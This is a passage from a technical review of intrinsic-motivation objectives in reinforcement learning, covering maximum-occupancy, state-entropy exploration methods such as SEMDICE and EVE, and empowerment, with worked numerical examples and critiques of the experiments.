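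The result even depends on the units. If we rescaled the torques to run from −0.5 to 0.5, the highest possible entropy would be zero, and no robot could gain anything by staying alive. On a scale from −10 to 10, the robot that used only a quarter of each range would collect 12.9 nats a step, so it would gain by staying alive. Its body and movements would be the same on both scales as on the original one.

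Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that values can't be negative when the number of actions is finite, but they don't discuss the continuous case. Their robots still learned to survive, presumably because their bodies can stay upright with fairly random torques. A body that needs more precise control, like the drone that soft actor-critic failed to fly, might not learn to survive.

The scale of the torques also affects what the comparison shows. The entropy of the robot's actions equals 5.55 minus their KL divergence from uniformly random torques. Maximising entropy with no other reward is therefore the same as training with a reward of 5.55 for every step alive and a penalty for being less than fully random. In the grid world, an agent with only such a penalty soon died. The robot's drive to survive comes from the constant 5.55, which depends on the units of torque. So the experiment compares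 two agents with a survival reward, one with an entropy bonus and one that acts randomly at a fixed rate. It supports the entropy bonus as a way to produce varied movement, but it doesn't show that the robot can manage without a survival reward.

### Keeping a neural network active but within limits

Brain activity varies even when an animal repeats a practised movement. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2024), in *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks*, propose that the nervous system generates as much of this variability as it safely can. They call the idea NeuroMOP.

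They tested it on a recurrent network, in which artificial neurons feed their activity back to one another. The network has 100 neurons with fixed random connections. Each neuron's activity lies between −1 and 1, and the network's activity is chaotic if nothing controls it. The agent is a separate controller with eight switches, each set to −1 or 1. A fixed random matrix turns the eight settings into an input current for every neuron. Certain patterns of activity are terminal states, after which the controller has only one action left.

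At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It calculates the network's next state for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible settings.
2. A second neural network, trained to satisfy the Bellman equation, estimates the value of each of these states.
3. The controller draws a setting from the exact softmax policy for these values, with γ = 0.9.

The controller has a perfect model of the network it controls, so only the values are approximate. Its actions are discrete, so their entropy lies between 0 and ln 256 ≈ 5.55 nats, and staying alive therefore can't have a negative value. If the controller set the input of each neuron separately, it would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ settings at every step.

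In the first task, the network "died" if its energy, a measure of its total activity, exceeded 0.11. The energy is 0 when every neuron is at −1, 0.1 when all are at 0 and 0.2 when all are at 1. After training, the network stayed below the limit for the full 1,000 steps. The controller varied its input in all eight available dimensions when the energy was far from the limit. Near the limit, it used only about seven, because the controller stopped making changes that would have pushed the energy too high.

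A survival-reward controller that chose 30% of its actions at random lived about as long, but it did so by nearly silencing the network. This makes sense because the controller can't switch off the random actions, and they do little damage when the network's activity is far from the limit.

In the second task, the activities of two chosen neurons had to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, a square that covers 1% of their possible range. The NeuroMOP network filled the square and let the other neurons vary widely. The survival-reward controller left the square unless its random actions were extremely rare. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote then started this controller at 50% random actions and cut the rate by a tenth after each of 100 rounds of training, ending at about 1 in 75,000. With this training the controller survived, but the two neurons stayed along one side of the square.

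A single value network also learned to keep the agent inside any of six shapes, including a plus sign and a heart, when an extra input specified the shape. The agent left the harder shapes sooner.

These results show that a controller can keep a chaotic system varied within tight limits. But the controller has perfect foresight, which makes this much easier. A brain would have to learn both the effects of its inputs and where the dangerous states are. Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote leave how to learn the dangerous states to future work.

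### Playing with objects

In *Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2024) report that MOP agents in navigation tasks were attracted to objects they could play with or use as tools to reach more of the space. In a harder version, two neurons of a fixed recurrent network controlled the agent's movements, and a MOP controller got the agent to cover all the available space.

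The objective explains both kinds of attraction. Suppose an agent has nine moves in an open cell and a nearby ball adds a tenth action, "kick". The agent can collect ln 10 instead of ln 9 nats per step near the ball, and this gain of 0.11 nats is enough to make it mildly prefer staying there. A tool can add far more. If a stick opens the way from a corridor with three moves per cell to a room with nine, the agent gains 1.10 nats on every later step, or a discounted total of 110 nats at γ = 0.99.

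The agent's interest in the ball again depends on how the designer counts actions. If the agent kicked the ball simply by walking into it, the ball would add nothing at β = 0 unless moving it opened up new places.

### Do animals behave this way?

Moreno-Bote and colleagues apply the principle to animals by putting path entropy at the top of a hierarchy. Below it are drives such as thirst, which signal that a terminal state is near, and below those are goals such as walking to a particular well. Once the animal drinks, its thirst disappears, but it still seeks varied paths. They argue that a single permanent objective avoids an infinite regress in which every goal needs a higher goal to explain it. But any permanent objective would do this, including survival, which they mention as another candidate, or a fixed reward function.

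The animal findings they cite are reasonable evidence that animals seek more than food and similar rewards. Zebrafish keep moving even though every place is equally rewarding and prey is nearby. Children choose harder games when they play for fun than when they want to win. (They also cite a maze study by Rosenberg and colleagues, which used mice, although they write "rats".) None of these findings favours path entropy over other explanations. A fish that keeps moving may find more food or be harder to catch, and a child may choose a hard game to learn.

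The principle fits badly with the finding that monkeys give up some reward to learn early what they are going to get, even when they can't change it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a monkey gets juice. An early signal that reveals the result just makes the 0.69 nats of uncertainty come earlier. With a meaningless signal that also varies at random, the monkey faces 0.69 nats now and another 0.69 later. A MOP agent with β above zero would choose the meaningless signal, and one with β = 0 would be indifferent. A desire for information explains the monkeys' choice more directly.

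The evidence from the brain can also be interpreted in other ways. In mice that explore without rewards, bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from rewards, make the accompanying movement more likely to recur and the sequence of movements that follows more varied. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that dopamine may encode −ln π(a|s), the surprise of an action. But they also describe the bursts as coinciding with movements at random, whereas this surprise is larger for rare movements. Comparing dopamine levels during rare and common movements would test the suggestion directly.

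Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote point to songbirds, which have a brain region that seems to add variability to their song. Adult birds vary their song less during courtship than when they sing alone. This resembles a controller that becomes more deterministic near a limit. But a failed courtship doesn't leave the bird with only one action for the rest of its life, so a reward for mating is at least as good an explanation.

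Studies of people don't settle which kind of variety matters either. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite Rens and colleagues (2023), who report evidence that people maximise entropy in free choices, and Brändle and colleagues (2023), who report that empowerment contributes to exploration in a video game. Moreno-Bote and colleagues list how to tell the theories apart as an open question.

The maximum-occupancy principle is hard to refute because it is flexible enough to explain opposite behaviours. If an animal does the same thing every day, it can be described as avoiding a terminal state, and if it does something new, as occupying path space. A strict test would fix the actions, terminal states and weights in advance and then predict how an animal's behaviour changes, for example as it gets hungrier. The experiments with simulated agents show that the principle can produce lifelike behaviour,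 but not that animals follow it.

### What the experiments leave untested

All these agents receive numbers that describe their situation directly, such as positions, joint angles and energy levels, so none has to work out where it is from camera images. If they received images, every flicker in the picture would also attract an agent with β above zero, as the noisy room did.

The experiments only partly cover unknown dynamics. The robot learned without access to its transition probabilities, but β was 0, so the objective contained no next-state entropy to estimate. In the noisy arena, where β was above zero, the designers calculated the bonus from a formula for noise they had added. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues leave learning transition probabilities to future work.

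An agent that learns by trial and error also has to find out what kills it. The robot could fall repeatedly during training and restart each time. An animal or a real machine can't learn about death this way, so it would need warning signals such as pain, or some knowledge of terminal states from the start.

None of the tasks required a long sequence of steps in the right order, such as finding a key, opening a distant door and reaching food behind it. The robot's food was only a short walk away. In the grid worlds, the program started with a complete model of what each action would do, so it could have computed even a long sequence. A learning agent would have to complete the whole sequence by chance at least once before it could learn that the food gives it a longer and more varied future.

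*Extending the Maximal Occupancy Principle in partially observable scenarios* drops a different assumption, that the agent sees its full state. The agent forms beliefs about hidden variables from noisy observations, such as weak smells, and uses them to plan. The demonstrations are still in grid worlds.

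## State-visitation entropy: covering the world before a task is known

An agent that maximises state-visitation entropy has to spread its time over as many states as it can reach, whereas one that maximises path entropy can wander among the same few states forever, because past visits don't affect its objective. Researchers mostly use state-visitation entropy to prepare an agent for tasks that nobody has chosen yet.

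With a discount factor γ, the share of its time that an agent spends in state s is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The agent maximises H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s). Hazan and colleagues published a method for this in 2019 that comes with a proof.

Ordinary planning doesn't work here because the natural reward for visiting a state, −ln d(s), is large for rarely visited states but shrinks as soon as the agent starts to visit them. An agent that pursues this reward can alternate between two regions without settling on a policy that covers both.

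### Averaging policies and averaging visits

A function is concave if its value at the average of any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. A concave function is easy to maximise, because a point that no small step improves is the best point overall. Entropy is concave in the visitation distribution d but not in the policy.

Suppose an agent makes two moves, each to the left or to the right. Two lefts take it to place A, two rights to C, and one of each to B. Policy 1 starts with a left move two-thirds of the time. After a left, it tosses a fair coin to choose the second move, and after a right, it always goes right again. Policy 2 is the same with left and right swapped. Both policies end in each place a third of the time, so the entropy of the final place is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, the maximum for three places.

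If we average the two policies' action probabilities in every state, the agent reaches A and C with probability 3/8 each and B with probability 1/4. The entropy is then 1.082, lower than under either original policy. Hazan and colleagues prove their result with a similar six-state example.

The agent can instead toss a coin once at the start to choose a policy, then follow it to the end. Its visits are then the exact average of the two policies' visits, and it reaches each place a third of the time. A single policy can also always produce the same visits. It is π(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s), where d(s,a) is the share of time the agent is in s and takes a. This policy also averages the two policies' action probabilities, but in each state it gives more weight to the policy that visits that state more often. After a first move to the left, it goes left again with probability 2/3, compared with 3/4 under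 the plain average.

### Two rounds by hand

The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues works with mixtures of this kind. It starts from any policy and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the visitation distribution d of the current mixture.
2. Give each state a reward equal to the rate at which entropy would rise with more visits there. Rarely visited states get the most.
3. Hold this reward fixed and find a policy that maximises it, with any standard method.
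4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a share η, and scale down the shares of the old ones.

An unvisited state would have an infinite reward, so the algorithm adds a small constant σ and uses r(s) = −ln(d(s) + σ) − d(s)/(d(s) + σ).

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a row of three cells. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. Let γ = 0.9, σ = 0.01 and η = 0.5. The first policy is to stay in cell 1 forever.

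| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward in round 1 | −1.00 | 4.61 | 4.61 | |
| Visits of the new policy (go to cell 2 and stay) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | |
| Visits of the mixture | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reward in round 2 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 4.61 | |
| Visits of the new policy (go to cell 3 and stay) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | |
| Visits of the mixture | 0.325 | 0.27 | 0.405 | 1.08 |

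In round 1, cells 2 and 3 are equally attractive, so we pick cell 2 arbitrarily. After two rounds the entropy is 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10.

The agent now stays in cell 1 on a quarter of its runs, goes to cell 2 on another quarter and to cell 3 on the remaining half. It does almost nothing within a run, so all the variety comes from differences between runs. The single policy that produces the same visit frequencies leaves cell 1 with probability 23% and cell 2 with probability 17% at each step.

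A third round shows why η should be small. The reward is now highest in cell 2. Giving half of the runs to a policy that stays there would lower the entropy to 0.97, while giving it a tenth would raise the entropy to 1.096.

Hazan and colleagues prove that the mixture can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of states. Entropy isn't smooth near zero, however, and when it is smoothed with σ, the number of rounds does depend on the number of states. To guarantee an entropy within 0.1 nats of the maximum on three states, their bound requires about 560,000 rounds, though two were enough here. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent assigns the maximum reward to every state where it hasn't tried each action often enough, so that it visits those states and learns their transitions. The number of runs it needs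 grows as a power of the number of states, so the method is efficient in theory but still takes many runs.

They also ran proof-of-concept experiments on a car in a valley, a pendulum and the four-legged Ant robot. In all three, the entropy rose with the number of rounds, and the agents covered more of the space than agents that acted at random. For the Ant, they reduced the 29 numbers that describe its state to seven (its position and five random combinations of the rest) and divided each into 15 or 16 intervals, which gives about 194 million boxes. They estimated the visits from 100,000 steps, which can reach at most about one box in 2,000. Counting visits no longer works at this size, because nearly every new state is the first in its box.

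### Measuring rarity by distance

Two methods from 2021, APT (by Liu and Abbeel) and RE3 (by Seo and colleagues), avoid boxes by measuring how far each state lies from other states. If the k-th nearest of N recorded states lies at a distance R in a space of D dimensions, the density of visits around the state is roughly k/N divided by the volume of a ball of radius R. That volume grows as R to the power D, so minus the logarithm of the density is D ln R plus a constant. States far from their neighbours are rare. Dropping the constants leaves the reward that Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, give for this family of methods:

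r(sᵢ) = ln ‖ zᵢ − zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ‖,

where zᵢ = f(sᵢ) is the representation of the state and zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its k-th nearest neighbour. For a few joint angles, f can leave the state as it is. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so f is usually a neural network, called an encoder, that turns the image into a short list of numbers. RE3 uses an encoder with random weights that never change, which spares it from training one.

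The agent spreads its visits evenly over the representation, so it may cover the world unevenly. Suppose an encoder maps the first metre of a corridor to a length of 1 and the second metre to a length of 10. An agent that covers the encoded corridor evenly spends 10/11 of its time, or about 91%, in the second metre. If the encoder maps two rooms to the same point, the agent gains nothing from visiting both. If the representation is raw pixels, a flickering screen changes it a lot, while picking up a small key barely changes it.

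Changing units does less harm in principle, because measuring position in millimetres instead of metres adds the same constant to the entropy of every policy. But an estimate from a limited number of neighbours can still change, because position then outweighs joint angles in deciding which states count as neighbours. A similar problem arises in a small MDP, where listing one cell as ten states gives it ten times the share of the agent's time. State-entropy agents therefore depend on how a designer or an encoder distinguishes states, much as maximum-occupancy agents depend on how a designer counts actions.

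### SEMDICE: learning from other policies' data

APT and similar methods save time by storing past states in a memory, called a replay buffer, and measuring distances to them. Lee and colleagues point out that this estimates the entropy of all the states the agent has visited, rather than those it visits under its current policy. If an agent spends a week in the left half of a building and the next week in the right half, the buffer covers the whole building even though the current policy covers only half. Correcting for the difference step by step is possible but becomes very noisy over long runs.

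SEMDICE instead searches directly over visitation distributions, where entropy is concave. It maximises entropy minus λ times a penalty for departing from the recorded data, and accepts only distributions that some policy could produce. This means that the time an agent spends in each state must match the flow of visits into it. Lee and colleagues turn the problem into one convex minimisation. The program assigns two numbers to every state, μ(s) and ν(s), and minimises

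(1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + λ E[ f*( (μ(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s))/λ ) ] + ln Σ exp(−μ(s)),

where the second average runs over the recorded steps and f* is a fixed convex function that follows from the choice of penalty. Here μ plays the part of a reward and ν the part of a value. At the solution, μ(s) equals −ln d(s) plus a constant. This is again a reward for rarity, but for rarity under the policy that the program is computing, whoever collected the data.

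The term μ(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s) measures how much better a recorded step is than expected, and it determines the step's weight. If the data come from an agent that spent 60%, 30% and 10% of its time in three cells, and the target is an even spread, visits to those cells get average weights of 0.56, 1.1 and 3.3. The program then trains a policy to prefer steps with high weights. Weighting cannot add a cell that is missing from the data, so the data must include at least a few visits to every cell.

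Lee and colleagues tested SEMDICE on 100 random MDPs with 20 states and four actions. They compared it with agents that acted at random and with agents that got bonuses for rare states, for rare state-action pairs or for states that were rare in the replay buffer. Of these, only SEMDICE converged to the policy with the highest entropy. The buffer-based agents filled their buffers almost perfectly evenly, but their current policies did not reach the highest entropy. SEMDICE also found the best policy when a random agent collected all the data. A method that used only fresh data also reached the best policy, but needed about 100 times as many samples. The mixture algorithm of Hazan and colleagues learned more slowly and had to store a growing list of policies.

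Lee and colleagues tested the methods on a car in a valley, where position and speed vary continuously. They saved each policy after 10,000, 100,000 and 200,000 steps, sampled 30,000 states from each saved policy and counted them on a 51 × 51 grid. SEMDICE's coverage grew and then settled, while APT and two other entropy-based methods, ProtoRL and MEPOL, kept changing their behaviour.

The result is no longer exact if transitions are random, because the program then minimises an upper bound instead of the true objective. The program also uses nearest-neighbour distances to estimate how common the recorded states are, so its results still depend on how states are represented. Lee and colleagues leave camera images to future work.

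### EVE: coverage from an eigenvector

*SEMDICE* removes the need for fresh data. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) present EVE, an algorithm that needs no sample runs if the transition probabilities are known. EVE has a slightly different objective, which has no discounting and maximises the entropy of state-action pairs. This is the entropy of the states plus the average entropy of the actions. On the eight-cell ring, the coin-flipper scores the maximum of ln 16 = 2.77 nats, and the clockwise walker scores 2.08.

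The reward for a pair is −ln d(s,a). To get around the fact that d depends on the policy, EVE uses a known result for agents that maximise average reward while staying close to a reference policy. One can write the transition probabilities, the reference policy and the rewards into a single matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. The matrix here has two, u and v (one for each side from which one can multiply), and the best policy's visits are d(s,a) = u(s,a)v(s,a). EVE puts this product back into the reward and eliminates v. With α = 1, this leaves a rule for u alone:

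u(s,a) ← √( Σ P(s′,a′|s,a) u(s′,a′) ÷ Σ P(s,a|s⁻,a⁻)/u(s⁻,a⁻) ).

P is the probability that one pair follows another under the reference policy. The first sum runs over the pairs that can come next, and the second over the pairs (s⁻,a⁻) that can come before. A pair gets a high u if it leads to pairs with a high u, or if few pairs lead to it. The new policy is the reference policy times u, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

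Suppose an agent moves among three cells in a row. "Forward" takes it to the next cell, or from cell 3 back to cell 1. "Reset" always takes it to cell 1. Under a random policy, the agent spends 57% of its time in cell 1, 29% in cell 2 and 14% in cell 3. We start with u = 1 everywhere. After one update, u is 0.71 in cell 1 and 1.41 in the other two cells, because four of the six state-action pairs lead to cell 1 and only one leads to each of the others. After two updates, the agent chooses "forward" 59% of the time in cells 1 and 2.

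Staying close to the random reference policy limits the entropy the agent can reach, so EVE repeatedly makes its latest policy the new reference. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that these updates never lower the entropy. In the example, the best policy goes forward 63% of the time in cell 1 and 65% in cell 2. Its entropy is 1.70 nats, compared with 1.65 for the random policy.

This policy still spends 49% of its time in cell 1 and only 20% in cell 3. An agent that always went forward would spend a third of its time in each cell, which maximises state entropy. EVE gives up some coverage because it also favours trying "reset" often. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the later task requires knowing what each action does or only reaching distant places.

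The evidence for EVE comes from a single grid, CliffWorld, in which a step off the cliff sends the agent back to the start. Over five runs, EVE's entropy came close to the theoretical maximum of ln(number of states × number of actions). EVE reached a higher entropy, in fewer updates, than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm and several methods that alternate between estimating visits and improving the policy. Adamczyk and colleagues show these results as curves and don't give scores. The comparison somewhat favours EVE because it uses undiscounted entropy, while several of the other methods discounted the future with γ between 0.8 and 0.99.

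The method also needs the transition probabilities in both directions, including which pairs lead to a given pair, though an agent could learn these probabilities. The proofs require deterministic transitions. Adamczyk and colleagues say that random transitions would need an extra loop and that EVE isn't suited to "noisy TV" problems. They propose the method as preparation for later tasks but don't test it on any.

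### Several agents

Two agents can each cover a space evenly but visit only a few of their possible joint positions. If they walk round the eight-cell ring side by side, each has a visitation entropy of ln 8 = 2.08 nats, but their joint entropy is also only 2.08 nats because each agent's position determines the other's. Two agents moving independently could reach 4.16 nats.

Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, compare how well an agent's current and previous observations fit with what its teammates observe now. They use the difference as a reward, which is meant to isolate the agent's own contribution. They tested this on simulated rovers that earn a team reward only if three to six of them observe the same spot at once. When there was only one spot and it was far away, rovers that maximised the entropy of their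 own observations failed, while rovers with the new reward learned to gather there.

The result shows that individual coverage isn't enough for such tasks, but it is less clear why the new reward works. The definition rewards an observation that fits well with the teammates' observations, but the published procedure reverses the sign before assigning the reward. In the rover tests, the program also multiplied the reward by the value of the spot whenever a rover came within range, so the agents had some information about the task.

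### Does coverage help with later tasks?

In theory, even coverage is the safest preparation. Lee and colleagues cite an argument by Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2022), who measure how hard it is to adapt to a task partly by the KL divergence between the agent's state visits after adapting and those before. Suppose there are three states and each possible task requires the agent to stay in one of them. After even coverage, the divergence is ln 3 = 1.10 nats for every task, which is the lowest possible worst case. If the agent had instead spent 80% of its time in the first state and 10% in each of the others, the divergence would be 0.22 nats for the first task and 2.30 for the other two.

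But no adversary chooses the later tasks. If nine tasks in ten concern the first state, the average loss from the uneven preparation is only 0.43 nats. A two-legged robot will probably have to stand, walk or run, so time spent exploring every way of lying on the floor may not help it much.

The standard test is the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has twelve tasks for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. An agent first practises for 2 million steps without a reward and then gets 100,000 steps with the reward for one task, such as flipping over or reaching for a target.

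Lee and colleagues ran SEMDICE on this benchmark ten times per task. It reached the highest estimated state entropy on the walker and the arm, and close to the highest on the four-legged robot. Some other methods nearly matched its entropy on the walker, but they took nearly all 2 million steps, while SEMDICE needed about 100,000. After training on the tasks, SEMDICE scored better overall than all the methods that seek prediction errors or varied data.

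SEMDICE had the most even coverage, but it adapted less well than CIC, a method from 2022 that learns distinct skills by maximising the mutual information between a skill and what the agent observes. Lee and colleagues believe that CIC's way of learning representations could improve SEMDICE too, but they haven't tested this. They also used smaller neural networks than the benchmark does but kept its other settings for the older methods, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

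Park and Lee report a positive result for their related method, which gives a bonus for states at the edge of the explored region. They trained a two-legged walker on this bonus alone for 2 million steps and then on the ordinary task, which it learned faster and with a higher final return. They tested this pretraining on only one robot, and their choice of which saved policy to continue from may have inflated the result.

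Their other experiments are evidence against rewarding coverage alone. RE3 was one of the four bonuses that failed on the walker with a distant reward. Park and Lee's method also uses RE3's distances to judge how new a state is, but it rewards states from which some actions lead to much newer places than others. At least on this robot, RE3's measure of novelty helped find the edge of the known region but was not enough as a reward by itself.

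On the benchmark, an agent practises for 20 steps without a reward for every step with one. That makes sense if practice takes little time, as in a simulator, or if one prepared policy serves many tasks. For a single task on a real robot, 2 million steps of practice could take more time than they save.

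## Empowerment: seeking places where actions make a difference

An agent can visit every state equally often without controlling where it goes next. On the rewired ring, for example, both actions moved the agent clockwise. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to places where its choice of action determines what happens.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it as a channel capacity. In communication engineering, the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can get through to a receiver. Here the message is the agent's next n actions, and what arrives is the state (or the agent's observation of it) n steps later:

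Eₙ(s) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | Sₜ = s),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions of the action sequence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, explain why this might be a general drive. People try to earn money, to lead a gang or to keep their blood sugar steady, and all of these give them more control over their surroundings. Unlike curiosity, such a drive also gives an agent a reason to act when it has nothing left to learn.

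### Three places, ranked by two drives

The values below are in bits, the usual unit for empowerment (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

At the first location, each of the four actions leads to a different result. If the agent picks each action equally often, the next state has 2 bits of entropy, and no uncertainty remains once we know the action. Empowerment is therefore 2 bits.

The second place also has four actions and four possible results, but every action leads to each result with probability 1/4. The next state again has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the action doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so empowerment is 0 bits.

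The third place has a two-way switch that ends up in the wrong position 10% of the time. It works like the slippery floor, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain once we know the action, and empowerment is 0.53 bits (0.37 nats).

The table compares empowerment with what a MOP agent gains in one step if it picks all actions equally often, with α = 1.

| Place | Next-state entropy | Empowerment | MOP gain, β = 0 | MOP gain, β = 1 |
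|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions, four results | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four actions, same random result | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Switch that fails 10% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.47 |

At β = 1, the random place is the best of the three for a MOP agent and the worst for an agent that seeks empowerment. The rankings differ because path entropy adds the term H(S′|s,a), weighted by β, while empowerment subtracts it. This term is the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the action is known. At β = 0, a MOP agent has no preference between the first two places unless they differ in what can happen later.

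Empowerment also avoids the problem of counting the same action several times under different names. Duplicate actions lead to the same result, so they give the agent no further messages to send. For the same reason, counting a blocked step into a wall as an action makes no difference, as long as the agent can also choose to stand still.

However, counting results has the odd consequence that the ability to die adds to an agent's control. The agent with two safe actions and a fatal one can bring about two results, being alive and being dead, because both safe actions lead to the same state. Its one-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit, and would fall to zero if we removed the fatal action. But an agent that always moves to the state with the highest empowerment would never choose to die, since a dead agent has none. The MOP agent with γ = 0.9, by contrast, chose death about once in a thousand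 steps.

### Computing the capacity

Choosing all actions equally often was best in the three places above, but it isn't always. Suppose that the switch is up and sometimes sticks. The action "up" always leaves it up, while "down" works nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it up too. "Up" is now the more reliable message, so the agent should send it more often. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works out how much more:

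1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. Calculate how often each result occurs overall. Here the switch ends up in the upper position 55% of the time.
3. For each action, calculate the KL divergence of its results from these overall frequencies. It is 0.86 bits for "up" and 0.65 for "down".
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. "Up" now has a probability of 53.6%.
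5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the probabilities stop changing.

The capacity is at least the average of the divergences, which is the mutual information, and at most the largest divergence. These bounds are 0.758 and 0.862 bits in the first round, and 0.763 and 0.780 bits in the second. At the end, the agent picks "up" 54% of the time, and both actions have a divergence of 0.763 bits.

In a deterministic world, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of different end states. An agent with nine moves in open space can be in any of 11 × 11 = 121 cells after five steps, so its empowerment is 6.9 bits. But a program that tries every action sequence has to check 9⁵ = 59,049 of them for five steps, and about 3.5 billion for ten.

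Salge and colleagues save time by trying only a random sample of action sequences. They used this method in a simulated world of blocks that the agent could rearrange. Agents with different bodies built different structures, each suited to what that body could do. Because the sampling was random, agents with the same body also found different ways of dealing with the same surroundings.

### The 2024 comparison with maximum occupancy

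Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared empowerment with MOP in the four rooms and on the cart-pole. In the four-room grid, the empowerment agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy. At every step it calculated the five-step empowerment of each state it could move to next and moved to the one with the highest value, choosing at random only if there was a tie. The agent stayed in the middle of a room, from which it could reach many states, until its energy ran low. Then it went to the food, and kept alternating between the two places. The MOP agent travelled through all four rooms.

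On the cart-pole, the empowerment agent looked three actions ahead and held each action for ten time steps, so its horizon was 0.6 seconds. It kept the pole close to upright with constant small corrections, while the MOP agent let the pole swing. The little randomness in its behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment, so a more exact calculation would make the empowerment agent even more predictable.

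Kappen objected that an upright pole on a cart has no more path entropy than a hanging one. This objection does not apply to empowerment, because empowerment depends on where the pole ends up. When the possible end states differ widely, it is easier to tell from them which pushes the agent chose.

This works only if the calculation includes some noise. An agent that chooses among five pushes three times in a row has 125 possible sequences. In an exact, deterministic model, nearly all of them would end in slightly different states, so empowerment would be close to log₂ 125 = 7.0 bits almost everywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore followed earlier work and blurred the predicted end states slightly. The amount of blur determines how far apart two end states must be to count as different results, so a designer again has to decide how finely to distinguish states.

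*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, a workshop abstract, reaches the same conclusion in a grid world and on a cart-pole. It describes empowered agents as drawn to unstable fixed points, such as a balanced pole, where a small push has a large effect. It adds little independent support because it uses the same kinds of environment.

The comparison favours MOP in several ways. The researchers who proposed the principle also ran the experiments and judged the agents by how much their behaviour varied, which is close to what a MOP agent maximises. The empowered agent looked five steps ahead, while the MOP agent in the rooms had a horizon of about 100 steps. The empowered agent also followed a greedy rule, always picking the next state with the highest score, which produces nearly deterministic behaviour whatever the score measures. Work on empowerment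 usually uses this rule, so the experiments are fair evidence about how researchers have used empowerment, but weaker evidence about how an agent that values control must behave.

### Can an agent plan for empowerment?

Instead of following the greedy rule, an agent could plan for a high total over many steps, as a MOP agent does. But mutual information doesn't add up over steps, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove with a small example. An agent's first action takes it to state 1 or state 2 at random. In state 1 it tosses a coin to choose between actions x and y, and in state 2 it always takes action z.

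The mutual information for the whole path is exactly 1 bit higher than the sum over the two steps. The extra bit arises because the agent's second action reveals which state it was in. If it took z, it must have been in state 2. This is information about the agent's habits, because the state influenced the action and not the other way around.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a form of empowerment that leaves out this kind of information. It is the maximum of

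Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁),

which counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next state, given the states that came before. The agent may also react to what it sees along the way, instead of fixing all its actions in advance. In an MDP, each term comes down to the mutual information between one action and the state that follows it, so a program can maximise the total with a Bellman equation.

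In a deterministic world, this version equals the logarithm of the number of different trajectories. Two steps on the firm ring give 2 bits, which is also the maximum path entropy, whereas counting only end states gives 1.58 bits. If nothing is random and each action in a state leads somewhere different, the two quantities have the same maximum, and the same random policy reaches it. An agent that followed this policy would behave like a MOP agent with the same horizon. Part of the contrast in the 2024 experiments therefore comes from counting end states and choosing greedily. The two drives conflict only when outcomes are random or several actions have the same effect.

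Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest setting β below zero in their own objective as another way to get an additive version. At α = 1 and β = −1, an agent gains H(A|s) − H(S′|s,a) per step. When all actions are equally likely, the gain is 2, 0 and 0.53 bits in the three places above, the same as empowerment.

The formula and mutual information differ in other cases, because the formula uses the entropy of the action where mutual information uses the entropy of the next state. If four actions all have the same certain result, the formula gives 2 bits, although the agent controls nothing. If two actions both lead to one of eight states at random, it gives 1 − 3 = −2 bits, whereas empowerment can't fall below zero. Being dead still gives 0 bits per step, so an agent whose whole life was this noisy would score higher by dying. A negative β penalises noise as intended, but it still rewards duplicate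 actions and can remove the drive to survive.

Others use empowerment as one part of a planner. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, by Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), an agent plans by combining routines that each achieve one goal, such as fetching a key that opens a mountain pass. Ringstrom and Schrater propose empowerment as a reason for choosing one goal over another. A key would then be worth fetching for the places it opens up, even if the agent got no reward for having it.

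### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

When a program can't list all the actions and states, it can train a neural network to guess the action from the states before and after it. Mohamed and Rezende took this approach in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). If q(a|s,s′) is the probability that the network gives to the true action, then

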